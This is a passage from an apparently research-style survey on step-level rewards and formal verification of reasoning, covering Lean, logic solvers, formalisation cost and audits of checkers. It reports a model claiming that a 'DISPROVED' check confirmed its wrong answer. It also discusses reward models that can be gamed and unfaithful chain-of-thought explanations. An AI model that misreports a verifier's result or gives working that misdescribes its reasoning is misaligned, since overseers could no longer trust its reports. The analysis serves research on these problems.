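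The goal-reduction reward has a clearer flaw. If a tactic starts with $g$ open goals and leaves $g'$, it earns $1-g'/g$, or 0 if that is negative. If we count all open goals in the earlier proof that $x<3$ when $x$ is 1 or 2, the tactic `cases` earns 0 because it turns one goal into two, although the rest of the proof depends on it. Both rewrites also earn 0. The two `norm_num` calls, which only check that $1<3$ and $2<3$, earn ½ and 1.

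The automation reward also works against process supervision, because it encourages a prover to replace several readable steps with one large call.

All three additions apply only to successful proofs, so a proof that fails at its third tactic still gets the same reward as nonsense. These experiments therefore don't contradict Kim and Yun's, which gave different scores to different parts of failed proofs.

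Ji and colleagues showed the model Lean's error messages and let it revise its proof. With 32 attempts, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the starting model's score from 63.1% to 65.5%, while training with error messages and one revision raised it to 68.4%. The first drafts from this second model solved only 64.7%, no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, so its advantage came from the chance to revise.

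A stronger starting model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, gained only one point from the same method. Ji and colleagues suggest that strong provers run short of useful training problems, because outcome rewards need problems that the model solves sometimes but not always. Tactic scores can distinguish between attempts even when all of them fail, so they could be more useful for strong provers. Kim and Yun's experiments don't settle whether they are, because their provers solved less than 60% of MiniF2F, while the best systems now solve nearly all of it.

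### A learned reward for Lean states

In *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model called Leibniz to judge proposed steps. It reads a Lean proof state and an informal proposal for continuing the proof, writes a critique, and scores the proposal from 1 to 5 for logic, clarity and alignment (how well it fits the current goal and hypotheses).

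Whole-number scores are too coarse for ranking many candidates, so the method also uses the model's uncertainty. If $P(i)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the score $i$, the reward is the expected value:

$$E[R]=\sum_{i=1}^{5} i\,P(i)$$

If a model gives a score of 3 a probability of 0.4 and a score of 4 a probability of 0.6, the reward is the weighted average, 3.6. Training moves this average toward scores from human experts, which can be fractions.

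Trained on about 1,800 examples, Leibniz ranked the correct proposal above a flawed one for the same proof state 84.6% of the time. GPT-4o did so 72.4% of the time without special training. A version of the small model with a separate numerical output reached 81.2% and came slightly closer to the experts' exact scores, but it wrote no critique.

Validity checks can accept steps that are true but useless, such as stating the Pythagorean theorem in a proof that $n\cdot n>0$ for a positive whole number $n$. The alignment score should be low for such a step. However, none of the three scores measures how close the proof is to completion, so thirty relevant but pointless substitutions might still score well.

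Many of the flawed proposals in the data were also synthetic. Nobody has yet used Leibniz to train a prover, and a prover in training would have many chances to find proposals that the reward model overrates. The researchers say that the scores can help choose or filter candidates but can't replace Lean's kernel.

### Solver verdicts as rewards in logic problems

Logic problems are a clearer test of step rewards because a solver can check each deduction quickly. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), a model writes its intermediate conclusions in a structured form and a formal prover checks them. The method, PRoSFI, combines the verdicts into one reward for the whole solution. A right answer earns 1 if every step passes and 0.3 if some don't, according to *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, which reimplemented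 the method. This discourages reaching the right answer by luck, but every step in a solution still gets the same credit. The PRoSFI paper lists more precise credit assignment as future work.

Proof-R1, the system in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, scores each step separately. Its problems come with the premises already written as formulas, which avoids most of the translation problems described earlier. Each step cites its premises, states a formula and names a rule such as modus ponens:

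| Result of the checks | Score |
|---|---|
| The step is malformed | 0 |
| The conclusion doesn't follow | 0.1 |
| It follows, but the step misuses its rule or adds nothing new | 0.3 |
| The step passes every check | 1 |

A step "adds nothing new" if it repeats an earlier conclusion, restates a premise or is true regardless of the premises. This rules out the easiest kinds of padding. Proof-R1 also traces the citations back from the final answer and gives credit for a right answer only to the steps that answer depends on.

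A new but irrelevant deduction can still earn a reward. Proof-R1 subtracts a baseline of at most 0.7 from each step's score and weights the difference three times as heavily as the outcome. A valid step that passes every check therefore has a positive advantage even if the answer never uses it.

The results are much stronger than those for Lean tactics. These are percentages for Qwen 2.5 7B on ProverQA, a set of logic problems:

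| Training | Right answers | Steps that apply their rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 47.3 | 12.5 |
| PRoSFI | 59.6 | 15.2 |
| Proof-R1 | 62.8 | 41.2 |

The last column is a strict measure because a step also fails if it relies on an earlier failed step. Proof-R1 trains directly on this check, so a large improvement on it is less surprising than the improvement in right answers.

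Both parts of the method improved accuracy on the hardest problems. The model reached 44.9% with the full method, 41.4% without tracing the answer's dependencies and 37.9% without checking the steps. Removing the tracing also made the number of steps differ more from the number in the reference proofs.

The researchers then compared how the two rewards would change the model's parameters. In the final layer, the changes pointed about 127 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean they were unrelated and 180 exactly opposed. Training for valid steps therefore partly worked against training for steps that support the right answer, which is direct evidence that validity alone is the wrong target, at least for this model.

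### Letting the model read the verdict

*Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that alternates between prose and short programs that call tools such as Z3, reading each program's output before it continues. The reward has no term for the solver's verdicts, although the paper's subtitle refers to a "bonus from formal-logic verification". A right answer scores the same whether the solver proved or disproved the steps before it. A well-formed response scores roughly 4 points if its answer is right and −2 if it is wrong, with deductions for faults such as too many tool calls.

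Cao and colleagues wanted to reward more than answers because they had found that 39.3% of steps in solutions with right answers failed a formal check, compared with 52.4% in solutions with wrong answers. Some of these failures are probably translation errors, but Cao and colleagues' reward does not directly reduce the rest.

Even so, Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 36.3% over six benchmarks after learning from ordinary worked solutions, and 49.8% after learning from solutions that included tool calls and their output. Reinforcement learning raised this to 51.9%, so most of the gain came from the worked examples. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of logical checking either, because the tools also did calculations that the model trained on ordinary solutions had to do in prose.

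The researchers report that the share of "satisfiable" steps rose from 14.7% to 17.0% during reinforcement learning, and they treat such steps as formally proved. But "satisfiable" only means that the formulas can all be true at once. In their worked example about demand curves, an "unsatisfiable" result proves the claim. The increase is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning became more valid.

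An earlier version of Cao and colleagues' method required an explicit verdict after every part of a solution, which made the model worse at mathematics. In one problem, the model had to find the smallest positive cube that is the sum of three consecutive whole numbers. The answer is 27 (8 + 9 + 10), but the model proposed 81, which isn't a cube, and wrote a confused program to check it. The program printed "DISPROVED", but the model wrote that the check had confirmed 81 "upon closer inspection" and gave it as the answer. Cao and colleagues then let the model calculate directly and use formal checks only where they suited the step, which substantially improved its mathematics scores.

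## What these units cannot express and how to measure the loss

Cao and colleagues' model did better at mathematics once it could skip the formal check where it didn't suit the step. Other systems need similar exemptions, because a lot of useful thinking isn't a matter of drawing conclusions from premises. Six kinds of reasoning fit badly into equation lines, numbered deductions and tactics:

| Reasoning | Which units fail | Workaround |
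|---|---|---|
| Choosing a plan | All three: "try induction" makes no claim, and a tactic carries out a plan without giving the reason for it | State the intermediate results and prove that they would give the goal |
| Modelling a situation | Equation lines start too late, and Lean accepts any well-formed statement | Write each modelling assumption as a numbered premise |
| Reading a diagram | All three, because they take only text | Write what the diagram shows as hypotheses |
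| Symmetry and analogy | Equation lines have no place for either, and a deduction "by symmetry" needs a model to judge it | For symmetry, prove that exchanging the symbols leaves the claim unchanged; for analogy, prove the new case separately |
| Weighing likelihoods | Equation lines and tactics, unless someone supplies numbers | Assign probabilities and check the calculation |
| Abandoning an approach | Finished Lean proofs omit it, and the first-error rule penalises the recovery | Keep the attempt in a separate branch and check only the claims that later steps use |

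Lean can check part of a proof plan. A writer can state each intermediate result with `have`, put `sorry` where its proof should go, and derive the goal from the results. If Lean accepts the derivation, the intermediate results together imply the goal. But one of them may be false, so Lean can accept a plan that cannot be completed.

Symmetry is easier to check. Suppose a proof that $\max(a,b)+\min(a,b)=a+b$ begins "by symmetry, assume $a\le b$". Exchanging $a$ and $b$ doesn't change the equation, so proving this case is enough. The same opening would be wrong for $\max(a,b)-\min(a,b)=b-a$, which is true when $a\le b$ but false when $a=3$ and $b=1$. Mathlib's `wlog` tactic (short for "without loss of generality") exposes the mistake because the user must prove that the other case follows from the assumed one.

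Inferences from diagrams are harder to capture. Euclid's first proposition draws two circles, each through the other's centre, and uses a point where they cross. Euclid never proves that they cross, because the reader can see it. *A Formal System for Euclid's Elements* (Avigad, Dean and Mumma, 2009) turns inferences of this kind into explicit rules. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, which matches Lean proofs to Euclid's step by step, argues that a formal proof cannot be completely faithful here because it has to fill the gaps that Euclid left.

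With likelihoods, the calculation is checkable but the starting figures usually aren't. If 2% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people, the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is

$$\frac{0.02\times0.9}{0.02\times0.9+0.98\times0.05}\approx 27\%.$$

Exact arithmetic can confirm this. It can't show that 2% is the wrong starting figure for a patient who already has symptoms.

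An abandoned attempt often contains one checkable claim, such as the counterexample that ended it. But a remark like "This is getting too complicated" is a prediction about effort, which can be tested only by continuing the attempt from that point and seeing how the continuations turn out.

### The price of writing everything out

Other arguments can be expressed in a formal language only after someone rewrites or expands them. *On a density conjecture about unit fractions* (2021) describes both problems in a number theory proof that took 9,255 lines of Lean. The paper's arguments often describe a procedure that eventually stops, and the formal version uses induction instead. Estimates that hold "for all sufficiently large N" needed long formal proofs, though they are obvious to a mathematician after a moment's thought.

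The usual measure of this expansion is the de Bruijn factor, the size of the formal text divided by the size of the original. L. S. van Benthem Jutting introduced it in 1977, after translating a textbook on the number systems into the early proof language AUTOMATH. *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* (2020) reports that the highest factor for any part of that book was 6.4. It says that others have reported factors of 3 to 6, and gives a factor of at least 20 for one of its own proofs.

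In *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson formalised a one-page proof about families of sets and got a factor below 1, meaning that the Isabelle text was slightly smaller than the paper containing the original proof. They describe 4 as more typical and 10 as not unusual. It helped that they had already formalised the background theory in earlier projects and that Isabelle's automation is good at filling small gaps. The original paper's size also includes its literature review and bibliography, which lowers the factor a little, but about 53 of the formal lines prove things that the paper leaves out, which raises it.

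At the other extreme, *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) estimates factors of 25, 21 and 13 for three projects, and attributes their size to steps missing from the original papers. The factor also depends on whether the files are compressed before they are compared. For one formalisation of logic, *A simplified framework for first-order languages and its formalization in Mizar* (2012) gives 5.4 for the uncompressed files and 3.3 for the compressed ones.

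For process supervision, how unevenly proofs grow when formalized matters more than how much they grow on average. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) expanded about 240 lines of detailed mathematical outline into about 650 lines of Lean, a factor of 2.7. Algebraic arguments usually grew by a small factor, but some arguments about eigenvalues grew tenfold because they needed new supporting lemmas. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project on the classification of finite simple groups, found an even wider spread. Two one-page sections of the same source needed 5,034 and 103,572 lines of Lean, including library code.

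A step in the prose may therefore correspond to a few formal steps or to thousands. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) describes a proof of about 13,000 words with 17 labelled theorems and lemmas, whose Lean version has at least 910 declarations. If we also count the numbered formulae and prose definitions, there are about nine formal declarations for each informal one (the paper says at least ten). Most of the verdicts on these declarations therefore concern statements that the original proof never made separately.

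Writing all this out is less of an obstacle than it was. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, had 30,000 Claude agents turn a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages into 130,000 lines of Lean within a week. They estimate this cost no more than a team of human experts would have.

### One theorem in 17 million lines or 76,000

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much a proof's length depends on how it is written. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines that he had found with the company's model Claude. Five days later Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, posted a version rewritten with colleagues and Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the compact edition has about 76,000 lines and the readable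 edition about 300,000, and that the theorem statements are identical to the originals.

The original is about 230 times as long as the compact edition, and the readable edition is four times as long. Unused code explains little of the difference. Jay (2026) reports in the Chinese news article *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that volunteers who tried deleting everything the final theorems didn't use could remove only about 8%, and their shortened version never compiled. The rest of the saving came from restructuring the proof.

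We can't yet calculate a de Bruijn factor for this proof because there is no complete prose version to compare it with. Rubinstein's working guide is 265 pages long, and its main inequality still depends on thirteen unproved hypotheses. However long the eventual paper is, the factor for the first Lean version will be about 230 times the factor for the compact one. Any figure that depends on the number of steps could differ just as much between the two versions.

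The formal record also omits how the argument came about. Part of the idea came from an analogy with a simpler problem, but a reader of the Lean code is unlikely to learn this, because only one file in the original proof contained any comments.

AI-written Lean tends to include more intermediate claims than human-written Lean, which may help anyone who wants steps to examine. Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, compared four AI-written libraries with Mathlib and two other human-written ones. The AI-written libraries introduced 12 to 21 new facts per hundred tactic steps, compared with 6 to 8 in the others. Authorship doesn't fully explain the difference, since Mathlib's own archive of one-off proofs has about as many claims per theorem as two of the AI-written libraries.

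But many of these intermediate claims don't make the proof smaller. *Studying proof data with proof theory* compared the size of proofs with and without their intermediate claims, and found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs and 13% of Mathlib's were larger with them. A proof with many `have` statements may therefore give a supervisor many claims to check without dividing the argument usefully.

### Proving the wrong statement

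Lean checks a proof against the theorem as someone has written it, which may not be the theorem they intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for any natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and any exponent $n$ of at least 3. The statement compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, so $a=b=c=0$ and $n=3$ is a counterexample. No proof of it can compile, but Lean can still accept a proof of a statement that is true and weaker than intended.

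It therefore matters whether a mistake makes the formal statement stronger or weaker. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists ways a formal statement can drift from the original: it may drop assumptions, change the objects, reverse an implication or weaken the claim. Dropping an assumption normally makes a theorem stronger, so a correct step is likely to be rejected, as with Fermat. Weakening the conclusion makes it easier to prove, so a faulty step may pass. Adding an impossible assumption has the same effect, as in the silent correction Cornish and colleagues described.

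Sometimes the formal theorem covers only part of what the paper announces. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never said that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who knows only that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume it does.

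Checking a statement can be quick or very slow. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case, even though the proof is 17 million lines long, because experts had already vetted a statement of it in Mathlib. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly the same one, so nobody had to read the proof to know what the theorem meant.

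The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. According to Xena, its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom, an AI company, has a proof of it. A mistaken definition would probably make the theorem false, so the proof is reasonable evidence against some mistakes, but it can't rule out one that makes the theorem easier to prove.

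Each prose step becomes its own small statement and, unlike a famous theorem, has no vetted version in a library. Liu and colleagues' test alone produced more than 30,000 of these statements, and reviewing that many by hand would take experts a lot of time. When a team turned a logic textbook into Lean for *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), its experts spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

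Language models can do the comparison with less effort, but their judgments can be inconsistent. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined ten pairs of translations in which GPT-5.2 had accepted one and rejected the other. Lean proved the two statements equivalent in nine of the pairs. In one pair, the statements were identical word for word, yet GPT-5.2 had scored one 10 and the other 2. The study picked these pairs because something looked wrong, so they don't give an error rate, but they do show that a single score from a model isn't enough to judge a translation.

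### Do strict formats make models reason worse?

A format might also harm the reasoning before any checker runs. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked language models to solve problems either freely or in formats such as JSON, which puts each part of an answer in a named field. Stricter formats often lowered scores on reasoning tasks, though they sometimes helped with classification. One cause was that GPT-3.5, on the Last Letters task, put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before working anything out. Letting the model write freely and then converting the text to the required format avoided most of the loss.

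Later that year .txt, a company that makes software for structured output, published a reply, *Say What You Mean*. It argued that the structured prompts in the original experiments were worse than the free-form ones. With better-matched prompts, a small Llama model did at least as well on the same three reasoning tasks with a required format as without one. The company had a commercial interest in that result, but its criticism was fair, because the original experiments had mixed the effect of poor prompts with the effect of strict formats.

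These were simple formats and models from 2024, and logical formats are more demanding. For example, Natural Program puts the citations before the statement, so the model has to choose its premises before writing the inference. The trouble Cao and colleagues had with compulsory verdicts suggests that the problem still partly remains.

Neither prose nor formal language has a clear advantage for provers. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote prose and each solved five of the six problems. Seed-Prover, which uses Lean for everything except geometry, solved four during the contest and a fifth afterwards. The systems used different models and computing budgets, so their scores are weak evidence about the effect of language.

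The 2026 results don't settle the question either. Some of OpenAI's papers had a finished prose argument before the Lean version was ready. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers over a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. For the Riemann hypothesis, there was a complete Lean proof but no complete prose account.

Working directly in Lean can leave a different gap, between the formal proof and one written for people. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) describes how AxiomProver, an AI tool, proved a number-theoretic estimate from the statement alone. The proof has about 3,500 lines, more than 1,000 of which establish a classical theorem that a human author could cite. At first glance it looked nothing like the argument in the paper, and to write a version for people, the researchers had to do much more than reformat it.

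Writing in prose and formalising afterwards seems safer for most reasoning, because it leaves the model free to explore, but it also brings back errors in translating the prose into formal steps.

### A valid step can misdescribe how the model got there

Even if a step is sound and accurately translated, it may not be how the model reached its answer. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that recalls $7\times8=56$ from memory but presents the working as $7\times7+7=56$. Any arithmetic checker will pass this working because it is correct.

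Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what caused the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and how they combined. Faithfulness is separate from fidelity, which concerns only the translation.

In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small models to write an explanation followed by short claims that a program could check. During training, they used a classifier to predict the program's verdict from the model's internal activity over the explanation. They hoped to tie the explanation to the verdict, since an explanation whose internal representation contained the verdict might also explain it properly.

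In an experiment on computer code, the classifier's predictions scored 98.6% on the paper's measure, but its explanations were usually wrong. One program sorted a list by repeatedly finding its smallest element. The model correctly predicted that the running time grows with the square of the list's length, but its explanation began "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass". In the examples the researchers reviewed, the explanations gave the right growth rate about 18% of the time, while guessing among the three options would be right 33% of the time.

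This result doesn't show how often a current model's explanations are wrong, because the models were the size of GPT-2 and the researchers deliberately trained them on explanations that didn't match the code. It does show that a verdict can be readable inside the model while the text describes something else. Giving the classifier up to 10,000 times more weight in training made no difference, because its score affects the internal representation but not which words the model learns to write.

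Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest rewarding the written text for agreeing with the checker. That would penalise the explanation about summing a list, but $7\times7+7=56$ would still get the full reward. To find out whether a step affects the answer, you have to change something and see whether the answer changes. In their simplest task, they replaced the model's internal activity over the explanation with activity from another example. The model's claim changed to match in 73% to 89% of cases after the special training, and in 31% without it.

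### Auditing a scheme on a sample of steps

A pass rate can't separate these problems. VeriCoT's were low mainly because of missing premises, and a high rate could just as easily come from a translator that repairs mistakes. A small audit by hand is more informative:

1. Fix the definition of a step, the checker, its time limit and the number of attempts.
2. Draw solutions at random and take a few steps from each, because errors in the same solution tend to be related. Include unusual working, since Mazdarani and Toxtli's models looked reliable until they met unfamiliar algebra.
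3. Ask two people to judge each step without seeing the verdict. Does it make a claim, and does the claim follow from what it starts from?
4. Run the checker and record whether the step passed, failed or never got a formal version.
5. Compare each formal version with the original. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has a model look for omitted content, added content and misreadings, and tells it to ignore whether the original is correct. People should do the same, or they may approve a translation because it has fixed an error.
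6. Count how many separate inferences a person needs to verify the step.

Here is an invented sample of 100 steps, with a Lean-based checker:

| Outcome | Sound | Faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate translation, passed | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Accurate translation, failed | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Inaccurate translation, passed | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Inaccurate translation, failed | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A claim, but no formal version | 6 | 4 | 10 |
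| No claim (plans, reflections) | | | 18 |

The checker received 72 steps, of which 60 were sound and 12 faulty. That gives four rates:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 72 of 100 steps | 72% |
| Fidelity | 64 of 72 translations | 89% |
| False rejections | 9 of 60 sound steps | 15% |
| False acceptances | 3 of 12 faulty steps | 25% |

The checker caught 9 of the 16 faulty claims in the sample (56%), or 9 of the 12 that reached it. Half of its 18 rejections were wrong, which would be a serious problem if they were used as training labels, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' audit found. All three false acceptances came from inaccurate translations. A stronger prover could fix at most the five false rejections in the second row, so improving the translator should come first.

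With only 12 faulty steps in the sample, the true false acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 57%. Estimating it to within five percentage points would take nearly 300 faulty steps, or about 2,400 steps in total if faulty steps stay this common. Taking extra steps from solutions with wrong answers, then weighting the results to match ordinary output, is less work.

Suppose the 72 steps also vary in size like this:

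| Inferences in the step | Steps | Average per step | Total inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| 2 to 4 | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| 5 to 10 | 9 | 7 | 63 |
| More than 10 | 3 | 25 | 75 |

The median step is a single inference, but three steps hold 75 of the 238 inferences, almost a third. The checker returns only one verdict for each of the three. An audit should report the largest steps along with the median, and someone should read those steps.

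It should also report results for whole solutions, because small error rates per step add up. LeanSide wrongly rejected few individual steps, yet Guo and colleagues found that it marked more than a quarter of the fully correct student proofs as wrong or incomplete.
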